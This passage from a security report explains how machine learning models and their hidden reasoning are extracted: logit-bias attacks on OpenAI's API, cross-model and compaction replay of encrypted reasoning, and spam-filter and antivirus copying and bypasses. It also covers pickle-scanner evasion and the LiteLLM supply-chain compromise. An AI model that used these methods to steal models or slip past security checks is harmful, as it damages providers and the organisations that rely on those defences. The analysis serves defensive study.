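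The number of answers an attacker needs does not depend on the amount of training data. If the insurer had trained its model on a million past claims, an attacker would still need only three answers.

### What the attacker loses without the probabilities

If the insurer's model returned only "check" or "don't check", the same three inputs would return "check", "check" and "don't check". Many other models give the same three labels. One has weights of 0 and −2 and a constant of 1, so earlier claims don't affect its answer.

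The attacker can learn more by finding the point where the label changes. For a customer with no earlier claims, it changes at half a year as a customer. To find this point, the attacker tries the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. About ten queries narrow a one-year range to a thousandth of a year. A similar search for a customer with one earlier claim finds the change at two and a half years. Together the searches take about two dozen queries, compared with three when the model returned probabilities.

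The two searches reveal the ratios between the parameters but not their size. A model with weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of 1 would make the same decisions, though it would give the first customer a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.622. This difference hardly matters to someone who wants to get a false claim past the model, but it matters more to someone who wants to sell a copy that also returns probabilities.

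Tramèr and colleagues found that, on larger models, attacks using only labels could still match the target on more than 99% of possible inputs but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Access to exact probabilities can therefore cut the cost of querying by up to 99%, though for a model as small as the insurer's the cost is trivial either way.

Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests, have no equations to solve. Confidence values still helped the researchers, because a value often identified the branch an input had reached. They could map the tests by changing one feature of an input at a time and watching for a new value. They copied one tree on the prediction service BigML with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013.

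### Why the method doesn't scale to a language model

Neural networks give equations too, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution that fits the answers. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a small network with 2,225 parameters:

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 97.23% |
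| 4,450 | 2 | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.99% |

At five queries per parameter, copying the insurer's 7-billion-parameter language model would take 35 billion queries, and the method probably wouldn't work. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why earlier exact attacks fail on such models. Some of those attacks change an input very slightly and measure the change in the output, but a language model takes text, which can't be changed by such small amounts. Language models also contain kinds of layer that the attacks can't handle, and their outputs aren't precise enough.

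Carlini and colleagues therefore started at the other end of the model, with its last layer.

### Reading the last layer from the scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a grid of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

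The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. LLaMA's smallest version has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so each list of 32,000 scores comes from only 4,096 numbers. The scores are therefore redundant, which lets an attacker work out the width from them.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
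|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| policy | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| the | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| no | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, the score for prompt C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. Prompt C adds no independent information, and neither would any further prompt, because two numbers produced every column. The number of independent columns is the rank of the table. An attacker keeps adding prompts until the rank stops growing, and the final rank is the hidden width.

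Computers round the scores of real models, so the columns never match exactly. The attacker instead looks for a sudden drop in how much each new direction adds to the table. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models with known widths and estimated the width to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same table reveals W, but not completely. Columns A and B are W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two grid made of the hidden vectors. If the weights in W were twice as large and the hidden vectors half as large, the scores would be identical, so an attacker can't tell from the scores which version is inside the model. Carlini and colleagues prove that for an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, nobody can recover W exactly from the scores. An attacker can recover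 W up to a transformation of this kind.

### Two harmless settings

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let developers raise or lower a token's score, for example to stop a model from using a certain word.

Together, the two settings gave up the full list. The researchers used logit bias to lift four tokens of their choice into the top five, next to the token that was already the most likely, and compared the results. Each query revealed four scores, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 queries per prompt. They then tested how much harder the attack became if the API returned less:

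| What the API returns, with logit bias available | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One log-probability | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No log-probabilities, only the chosen token | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without log-probabilities, the paper's best attack needed about 15 times as many queries per score. The paper puts the overall saving from having both settings at a factor of ten. This gain is smaller than the hundredfold one for small models, and it comes from combining settings that were each useful to honest customers.

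With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

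OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The paper says that recovering the layer "worked for all five", but its results table marks that attack as not carried out on the last three models, to protect the weights. The table is probably right, because the abstract reports a full recovery only for ada and babbage. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

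Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt, which could have revealed scores at every position in the text with one long query.

### Why one layer is far from a whole model

If the insurer's language model had the same dimensions as LLaMA's smallest version, its last layer would have 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, weights, which is about 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the other 98%, because the earlier layers include nonlinear calculations. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

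The final layer matters more when the rest of the model is public, because it is then the only secret part. The paper mentions earlier work on such models by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. The insurer's adapter would be safer from this attack because it changes grids throughout the model.

The hidden width is useful in itself because it tends to rise with the total number of parameters, so it gives a rough idea of a secret model's size. An attacker who finds the insurer's configuration file through one of the tracker flaws can read the width there, along with the rest of the architecture. Going by OpenAI's models, reading the width from the file would save between $1 and $800 in queries.

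Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and published it the same month in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 in queries. Their estimate became public even though OpenAI wanted to keep the width private and Carlini's group, which had confirmed the exact figure with OpenAI, couldn't publish it.

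Finlayson and colleagues also note that a single full list of scores can identify which model produced it, and that changes in the lists can show that a provider has updated a model. A customer might want to know both. The insurer, for example, may have tested one version of a rented model and want to know whether the provider has quietly replaced it.

Later work has extended the idea without recovering the remaining 98%. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies in theory whether an attacker can efficiently steal a whole model if it is simple enough. The class it studies includes hidden Markov models, which are far simpler than transformers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines what the scores reveal about the input instead of the weights. Its researchers could predict details of the input that the question hadn't asked about, with better-than-chance accuracy,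 from as few as the top 20 scores. This is a privacy problem for the person who supplied the input, but it doesn't make the model easier to copy.

### Hidden reasoning that passes through customers' computers

Distillation doesn't require recovering any of the original model's weights, because the copy only has to perform like the original. Since 2024, the most valuable thing a leak could add to the visible answers has probably been the model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their providers show customers only a summary of those steps.

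Customers who use the API still receive the full reasoning in encrypted form. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the customer's program is meant to send this block of data back with the next request without reading it. The provider then doesn't have to store the conversation. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) compares the block to an encrypted cookie, the kind of file a website leaves in a browser to recognise a visitor. It adds that providers used one encryption key for whole families of models so that developers could switch models mid-session.

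That convenience caused the first flaw. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that a customer could give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model would write it out as plain text. The attack worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The provider's servers decrypted the reasoning for whichever model received it, so the customer didn't have to break the encryption. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, smaller models were more likely to reveal the reasoning because they get less training in how to behave.

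All three companies changed their APIs. OpenAI's August protection stopped customers from replaying one model's reasoning into another, but it did not cover a feature called compaction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. In compaction, a model compresses a long conversation into a shorter encrypted item so that the conversation can continue. Compaction ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning, and the protection still allowed that model to read its own reasoning.

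The security firm Xint found that reasoning could pass through this gap:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question and produced encrypted reasoning.
2. The compaction feature packed that reasoning into a new encrypted item.
3. An older model, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o, received the item and reproduced the reasoning as readable text.

Xint reported that this worked at every level of reasoning effort it tried. It discovered the flaw in August and published its findings on 26 October. OpenAI confirmed the problem, paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on 23 October, but has not publicly described the fix.

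Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI confirmed in a statement on 30 September that outside researchers had found "cross-model and conversation-compaction vulnerabilities". This probably refers to Xint's report. If so, OpenAI publicly acknowledged the flaw about three weeks before it finished fixing it.

Xint's flaw was one of several ways to get at the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. Attempts to recover reasoning for the current request succeeded 22.9% of the time, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.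 OpenAI reports that both figures are below 1% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Does the leaked reasoning make distillation cheaper?

Xint showed that it could read reasoning OpenAI meant to hide. It argued that the flaw made it possible to distill OpenAI's best models at scale, but it didn't report training a model on the extracted reasoning. Townsend (2026) describes the flaw as "potentially" making distillation cheaper, which is more cautious than his headline, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*.

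Xint supported its argument by citing real campaigns described in OpenAI's September statement and in an Anthropic report, which attributed seven distillation campaigns to laboratories based in China. Tom's Hardware also reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and had Claude turn it back into text in new sessions. If these accounts are right, competitors think the reasoning is worth the effort of recovering, but the accounts don't show how much a competitor saves by training on it.

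OpenAI has tested part of this question by training two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the exact reasoning, while the other learned from what a customer normally sees, including the final answers and summaries of the reasoning. A distiller can get these summaries without exploiting a leak.

After the first round of training, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After a further round of training for both students, it was ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. With less, the other student did better. Asianet Newsable omits this and reports only that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets".

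OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit how much dangerous cyber skill a copy picks up. That is a fair reading of the first round, but the second round supports it less. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, since it sells access to the models and has accused competitors of copying them. The comparison measures how well the students perform, so it does not directly show how much money a leak would save. Estimating that would require knowing how many ordinary answers a distiller could do without.

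The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that the student's ability also depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much computing power is available for training. A leak of reasoning improves each output, but the distiller still needs the computing power to train on it. When the reasoning is hidden, distillers can replace some of it by training another model to write plausible steps that lead to the visible answer.

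The August researchers looked for signs of copying in finished models. Using 90 questions, they gave several open models the first few words of reasoning captured from closed ones. For some prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued in strikingly similar wording, while models from DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines showed no such similarity to Claude. According to The Indian Express, the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Similar training data could also produce similar wording, and even proof of copying would not show how much the captured reasoning had saved the copier.

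### Logs can replace queries

A leaked log of other people's queries may already contain the answers an attacker needs to rebuild a model. If the log for the insurer's claims model included inputs and exact probabilities, three suitable entries would be enough to solve for the model's parameters. The attacker would send no queries, so a query limit would not help and there would be no unusual traffic to notice. For Tramèr and colleagues' logistic models, the log would have needed 41 independent entries on average.

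Logs can also hold a model's reasoning. Developers often save the full record of their exchanges with a model, including the encrypted blocks that contain its reasoning, and some publish these records with their code. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* collected 315,320 such blocks from public repositories, decoded them, and found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. The people who published the blocks presumably thought nobody could read them.

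A distiller could have used the same method to collect reasoning that other customers had paid for. Each trace would have cost the distiller almost nothing, but its content would have depended on what those customers were doing, so it might not have suited the distiller's purposes. OpenAI has since closed the pathway that let one person recover the contents of another's encrypted reasoning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

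### When is a feature a vulnerability?

Green had raised the problem of replayed reasoning by early June 2026, two months before the August paper. OpenAI and Anthropic replied that replay was a feature for keeping track of a conversation, not a security flaw, according to Summarised Essays' *lets talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). By the end of October, however, OpenAI had confirmed two attacks that relied on replay and paid a bounty for one.

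The usefulness of these features helps explain the first response. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping a model's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one puzzle game in the benchmark, whereas no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Removing the features would have stopped the leaks but made the product worse. Logit bias also had legitimate uses.

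Usefulness therefore can't settle the question, and neither can whether the software works as documented, since OpenAI's log-probabilities and logit bias both did. A better test is whether the interface prevents customers from recovering something specific that the provider has chosen to withhold. In 2016 Amazon and Google let customers query models but not download them, so an API that revealed every parameter in 41 answers fails the test. An API also fails if it reveals the weights of a secret last layer or turns encrypted reasoning back into text. It passes if customers can only use its visible answers for ordinary distillation.

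The test depends on what the provider has decided to keep secret. The insurer may never have considered whether its claims model should return 0.622 or just "check", and someone who reports the extra digits may hear that the model is working as intended. But at least one such report, about the scores that Proofpoint's email filter attached to messages, received a CVE identifier.

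## What goes wrong in security products that contain or guard models?

Many security products contain a machine learning model. Email filters use one to recognise spam, and antivirus programs use one to recognise malware. People who copy these models usually want to get past them. They can change a message or program until the copy accepts it before trying it on the real product. Other security products guard the models that a company builds or rents, by scanning model files for hidden code or storing the keys to model services. A flaw in one of these products can expose whatever it guards.

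### Proofpoint: a score on every email

Proofpoint's Email Protection filters messages before they reach a company's mail server. It scored each incoming message and wrote the scores into the email's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Customers used these headers to see the filter's results in systems that handled the message later.

The scores were meant for the company receiving the email, but a sender could get them too. Suppose a fraudster writes to a nonexistent address at the insurer. The filter scores the message and passes it to the insurer's mail server, which can't deliver it and sends back a bounce message. The bounce includes the headers, where the fraudster can read the scores.

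Nick Landers and Will Pearce, of the consultancy Silent Break Security, used such scores to build a copy of the model. They presented the work in September 2019 in *42*, a talk at the DerbyCon security conference, and published their code under the name Proof Pudding. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), the text that accompanies the code, they describe its purpose as "stealing scored datasets" and creating "a copy-cat model for abuse". MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sets out the method:

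1. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers.
2. The headers held several scores. The researchers checked how these rose and fell together, and chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it was related to the scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, and a higher score meant a safer email.
3. They turned each email into a "bag of words", which records the words in a message but ignores their order, and trained a neural network to predict the score from it.
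4. They searched the copy for words that affected the score. Examples from high-scoring samples included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", while low-scoring ones included "software", "99" and "unsub".
5. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails, and the real filter gave these better scores.

Exact scores make the third step much easier. If two messages differ only in the word "software" and score 640 and 590, the fraudster learns that the word lowers the score by about 50 points. If the fraudster could see only whether the insurer's filter had delivered each message, both would probably have arrived and the fraudster would have learned nothing. With a trained copy, they can test thousands of other words on their own computer without sending another email.

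The copy doesn't have to be very good, because the fraudster only needs to know which words help and roughly how much.

### How serious is a leaked score?

The flaw is CVE-2019-20634, and it affects the product up to 8 September 2019, according to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*. Its assessment changed considerably in the months after publication. A vulnerability listing, *Proofpoint Email Protection Reverse Engineering Vulnerability* (2020), preserves the history:

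| Date | Change to the entry |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2020 | MITRE published it without naming a type of weakness |
| 2 April 2020 | NIST rated the harm to confidentiality and integrity as high, and chose CWE-20, improper input validation |
| 24 April 2020 | The entry gained a link to Proofpoint's response |
| 5 May 2020 | NIST rated the attack as harder, the leak as minor and the harm to integrity as nil |
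| 21 July 2021 | The type of weakness changed to CWE-697, incorrect comparison |

Under CVSS 3.1, NIST's first set of ratings gives a score of 9.1 (critical) and its second gives 3.7 (low), although the emails, the headers and the attack were the same in both cases.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) also gives 3.7, and argues that the model is one part of a larger system. Most customers also use a newer engine that updates its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores would not match it. Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes. The response adds that the copied score is an intermediate result that the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and that the model plays no part in detecting malware. Customers can stop the bounces by having the filter check that a recipient exists.

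These are good reasons to doubt that a better score guaranteed delivery. MITRE ATLAS describes the better scores as a bypass of the system, but the scores alone can't show that there was one. Still, the researchers chose a score related to the filter's other judgements, so improving it probably helped emails get through. Proofpoint also accepted that the flaw affected every version of the product, and told customers they could remove the leak by switching off the header without making the filter less effective.

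The low score is defensible under CVSS, which measures harm to the vulnerable product. The filter leaked a few numbers, but nobody altered its data or took it offline. Most of the harm comes later, when an employee of the insurer trusts a fraudulent email that the filter should have stopped.

The weakness category assigned to the flaw is harder to defend. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) still lists the flaw under "incorrect comparison", a category for programs that compare two things wrongly, such as a login page that accepts half a password. None of the accounts of Proof Pudding describes such a mistake. The filter disclosed its scores to the wrong people. CWE-200, the category for exposing sensitive information, would fit better, though not perfectly, because no single score was sensitive and the damage came from collecting many of them.

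The vulnerability listing attaches general attack patterns to each entry, and because Proof Pudding is poorly categorised, its patterns include blind SQL injection (a way of extracting data from a database) and buffer overflows, which are unrelated to it. Anyone who searches the catalogue by type of weakness for flaws that leak models will also miss Proof Pudding. Path traversal and unsafe deserialisation have had their own categories for years, so statistics based on CWE probably count those flaws much more reliably than flaws that help people rebuild a model.

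### Cylance: the model on the customer's machine

Landers and Pearce needed a copy of Proofpoint's model because they couldn't access the original. Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product, put its model on each customer's computer to detect malicious programs. An attacker with one installation could study the model directly and test files in private.

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's AI antimalware in 2019, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They found that the model relied heavily on strings, the pieces of readable text inside a program, and was strongly biased in favour of one video game. SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Skylight added strings from the game's main program to the end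 of malware. This didn't change what the malware did, but Cylance's model now tended to accept it.

Skylight's post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. It adds that the difference hardly matters, since even at 50% an attacker could easily find a file that got through.

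Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019, the day Skylight published it, and sent customers an automatic patch on 21 July. The patch added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance considered the flaw fully fixed, but CERT/CC wrote that "we do not expect an easy solution", because attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. CERT/CC based this on experience with image recognition and said it knew of no public evidence about program files.

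An experiment on Kaspersky's antivirus, also recorded in MITRE ATLAS, supports CERT/CC's view. The product extracted a file's features on the user's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud, so the researchers couldn't inspect the model. They reverse-engineered the extraction program to learn which features it used, then scanned malicious and clean files with the product and trained a substitute model on its verdicts. Most of the malware they adapted to fool the substitute also got past the real product. Keeping the model in the cloud protected its weights from theft, but the verdicts and the list of features were enough to build a useful substitute.

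CERT/CC's note lists no CVE identifier for the Cylance flaw, which let unskilled attackers hide malware from the antivirus program. Proofpoint's leak of spam scores does have a CVE identifier.

Language models may be making this kind of study faster. In *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (2026), Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec writes that his colleagues examined five commercial products that protect individual computers. He says that with a language model's help, work that had taken skilled people weeks took days. His colleagues could often learn enough about a product's local models, scoring thresholds and exclusion lists to see what it ignored. Elze names no products and gives no measurements, and TrustedSec, which tests defences, benefits from reports that they are weak. The claim is still plausible, because a product that makes decisions on the customer's machine has to keep some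 of its decision logic there.

Elze accepts that vendors can use language models to find the same weaknesses, and that their access to the source code gives them better information. But he argues that attackers use a discovery within days, while vendors need weeks or quarters to deliver a fix. Cylance delivered its fix in three days, but nobody could be sure it covered similar tricks, which slowed the defence.

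### Models inside phone apps

Ordinary apps also put models on their users' devices. The insurer might offer an app that estimates the cost of repairing a car from a photograph. If the model runs on the phone, the app works without a connection and the photograph stays private. But anyone who installs the app, including a competitor, then has a copy of the weights.

Getting the models out can be simple. In another case in MITRE ATLAS, researchers searched the code of apps from Google's store for keywords and file endings associated with TensorFlow, then extracted the models with a standard unpacking tool. This gave them full access to the models in compiled form. They needed the models to show that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in one and repackage the app.

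*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app markets. Of the apps that contained models, 41% left them unprotected. Many of the others used weak protection. Some apps shared the same encrypted model, and the researchers could recover encrypted models with what they called "unsophisticated analysis". They estimated that a leaked model could be worth millions of dollars to an attacker. Someone with a copy could also get past apps that use a model to check a user's identity.

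The percentage is more than six years old and may have changed a good deal. The underlying problem remains, because a phone that runs an encrypted model must be able to decrypt it. Unless special hardware protects the key and the decrypted weights, someone who controls the phone can find both. They don't need a software bug, because the developer chose to ship the model to the phone.

### Why model scanners miss dangerous files

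A company that downloads models worries instead that a file will attack its systems. Hugging Face runs several checks on uploads, according to Digregorio and colleagues. ClamAV, an antivirus program, looks for known malware, and another check looks for passwords and keys that developers have accidentally left in. A third lists the suspicious modules, or packages of Python code, that a pickle refers to. Protect AI and JFrog also scan models on the site.

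Picklescan, an open-source tool, does the third of these jobs. It reads a pickle's instructions without carrying them out, finds the functions they name, and compares these with a list of dangerous ones. This is much safer than opening the file to see what happens, but the scanner and the program that later loads the model are separate pieces of software. They can interpret the same file differently:

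| File | What a scanner might do | What the loader might do |
|---|---|---|
| A pickle with an unusual file ending | Take it for another format and skip the pickle check | Recognise the pickle from its contents and open it |
| A damaged archive with a pickle inside | Report an error and read no further | Ignore the damage and read the pickle |
| A pickle that breaks off halfway | Fail to read it and find nothing | Run the instructions before the break, including hidden code |

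In each case the scanner finds no dangerous function because it never examines the instructions the loader runs. If the insurer's pipeline treats "nothing found" as "safe", it deploys the file. MLflow had a related problem with paths, because it checked an address in one form and used it in another.

Even when the scanner reads the file correctly, it can miss an attack because its list of dangerous functions is incomplete. Suppose a Python installation contains 300 functions that an attacker could use to run code, and the list names 290. The attacker needs only one of the other ten. Each new package on the machine may add more, and some functions look harmless because they only load another file, which contains the attack. Scanner updates can add only the functions that researchers have reported.

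PyTorch's "weights only" setting avoids both problems because it lists what a file may contain instead of what is forbidden, and the loader itself enforces that list.

A scanner is still useful against crude attacks. Relying on it becomes dangerous when a company relaxes its other defenses as a result, for example by letting the pipeline that opens scanned files read the whole model registry.

### LiteLLM: a security scanner as the way in

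LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets developers reach hundreds of language models from different providers through one interface. The insurer could use it to avoid connecting each of its programs separately to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gateway must hold a key for every service it uses, which makes it attractive to thieves.

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM through a security tool, Trivy. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, which scans software for known flaws, in their automated process for testing and publishing new versions. NSFOCUS's *AI Infrastructure LiteLLM Supply Chain Poisoning Alert* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a group that compromised Trivy and used it to steal LiteLLM's credentials for publishing on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. The group could then publish its own code as an official LiteLLM release.

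Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives a timeline for 24 March, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They publish version 1.82.8, which adds a file that Python reads whenever it starts |
| 11:48 | Researchers at FutureSearch discover the malware after it crashes their system |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the public report with spam and use maintainers' accounts to close it |

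Because of the extra file in version 1.82.8, any Python program run in the same environment would trigger the malware, even if it didn't use LiteLLM. The file also led to the malware's discovery, because the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine failed. Without that flaw, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

LiteLLM's founders say in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. But an alert from England's NHS Digital reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, just under three hours after the first upload. The longer figure fits the timeline better, since a 40-minute window would have ended at 11:19, before FutureSearch found the malware.

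The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, keys for Kubernetes clusters, the private keys behind websites' security certificates, cryptocurrency wallets, and information about the machine. It also installed itself to survive a restart. According to *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image fixed the exact versions of its packages. The developers paused new releases and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

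OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These totals do not show how many credentials the attackers took or used.

Attackers exploited the compromise against real users. The accounts describe stolen credentials, and nobody has reported that the attackers took a model artefact. A stolen cloud key could still give a thief access to model weights, and a key for a private model would let the thief query that model at the owner's expense.

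An earlier attack of the same kind also took files. Somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI called `torchtriton`, the name of a component of PyTorch's test releases, and Python's installer chose the malicious one. MITRE ATLAS records that the package collected the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder, which could have included a data scientist's logs or configuration files. It sent them out inside DNS queries, the short messages that computers use to look up web addresses. Each query carries very little data, so the method suits a password or a settings file much better than 14 GB of weights.

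Attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time, seven months after the first. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Oct 21, 2026 LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* that attackers got into the release process and published a version that stole credentials and loaded remote-control tools. The malicious version also reached the Docker registry, which had been safe in March. After the first attack, the company had built a new release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. If the attackers got into that process, the improvements were not enough.

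### Features that a security tool needs

Some of these failures occur because staff need to know why a filter blocked an email or a scanner rejected a model, and the same explanation helps an attacker adjust the next attempt. Proofpoint could hide its scores from senders with little downside, because senders had no use for them. The maker of an open-source scanner can't hide its results, because attackers can run the tool on their own computer and keep changing a file until it passes.

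Security tools also tend to have broad access. Elze points out that protection products on Windows run services under SYSTEM, an account with almost complete control of the machine, so a flaw in one can give an attacker that control. But tools differ in how much access they need. A gateway such as LiteLLM can't work without keys to the models behind it. A scanner that looks for flaws in code doesn't need the credentials for publishing that code, but LiteLLM's attackers used access that Trivy, one such scanner, had without needing it.

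A scanner for model files has to read suspicious files that other software should avoid. Each format it supports requires more parsing code, which can contain bugs. Elze lists memory corruption and unsafe deserialisation among the flaws to look for in defensive products. Ollama's memory leak began with a file whose description didn't match its contents, and a scanner has to handle the same kind of mismatch. If the scanner runs on a machine that can read the company's models, a bug in it can leak them before anyone has loaded the suspicious file.

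## Why do the same mistakes keep recurring?

A model scanner, an experiment tracker and an inference server do different jobs, but the flaws that make them leak have much the same causes. Seven of these causes account for most of the disclosed leaks:

| Cause | Closest CWE type | Example | Artefact at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function | Ollama's push function | Every model on the server |
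| Unchecked paths | CWE-22, path traversal | MLflow's source folders (CVE-2023-1177) | Any file the tracker can read, including models |
| Unsafe deserialisation | CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data | Hugging Face's conversion service | Private models that users' tokens can open |
| Unchecked sizes | CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) | Prompts and keys in memory |
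| Over-broad service identities | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Vertex AI's Agent Engine | Every model in the customer's storage buckets |
| Trust in predictable names | CWE-340, predictable identifiers | Vertex AI's default staging bucket | The model a developer is uploading |
| Excessive output | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information | Proofpoint's spam scores | No stored file, but enough scores to train a copy |

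Databases and researchers don't always assign these flaws to these types. Oligo classified the flaw in Ollama's push function as CWE-285, improper authorisation, and NIST still lists the Proofpoint score leak under "incorrect comparison".

Unchecked paths, unsafe deserialisation, unchecked sizes and predictable names all involve a program acting, without first checking it, on something an outsider controls, such as a path, the name of a function, a count of elements or a storage bucket. A programmer can often fix this with a single check. Ollama's fix for Bleeding Llama, for example, compares two numbers. But even a short check can be hard to get right, as MLflow's long run of bypasses shows.

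Missing authentication and over-broad service identities are usually deliberate choices, so a reviewer who looks for faulty lines of code won't find any. Missing authentication also lets more people exploit any other flaw in a server, and an over-broad service identity lets them take more. If Ollama had required a login, for instance, only people who could log in could have exploited Bleeding Llama.

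A program that produces excessive output may be working exactly as its developers intended. The extra detail counts as a leak only once someone has decided that it should be secret.

Design choices that cause security flaws often don't receive CVE identifiers, though coding mistakes usually do. Ollama's maintainers disputed the push problem, and Google said the services behind two of the Vertex AI findings were working as intended. CVE counts therefore tend to miss flaws caused by design choices.

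### What vulnerability counts measure

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) searched the issues (public problem reports) of popular machine learning projects on GitHub for words such as "vuln" and "attack". They found 3,236 matching issues from 289 projects. Only 350 of them, from 94 projects, contained a properly written CVE identifier. Those 350 issues mentioned 897 distinct CVEs, and the researchers validated and later processed 834 of these.

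This count measures what people discuss in issue trackers, not the number of flaws in the projects' own code. The Linux kernel accounts for 45 of the occurrences and vim, a text editor, for 38. A machine learning project is unlikely to depend on a text editor, so somebody probably ran a vulnerability scanner on a container that included vim and pasted the results into an issue.

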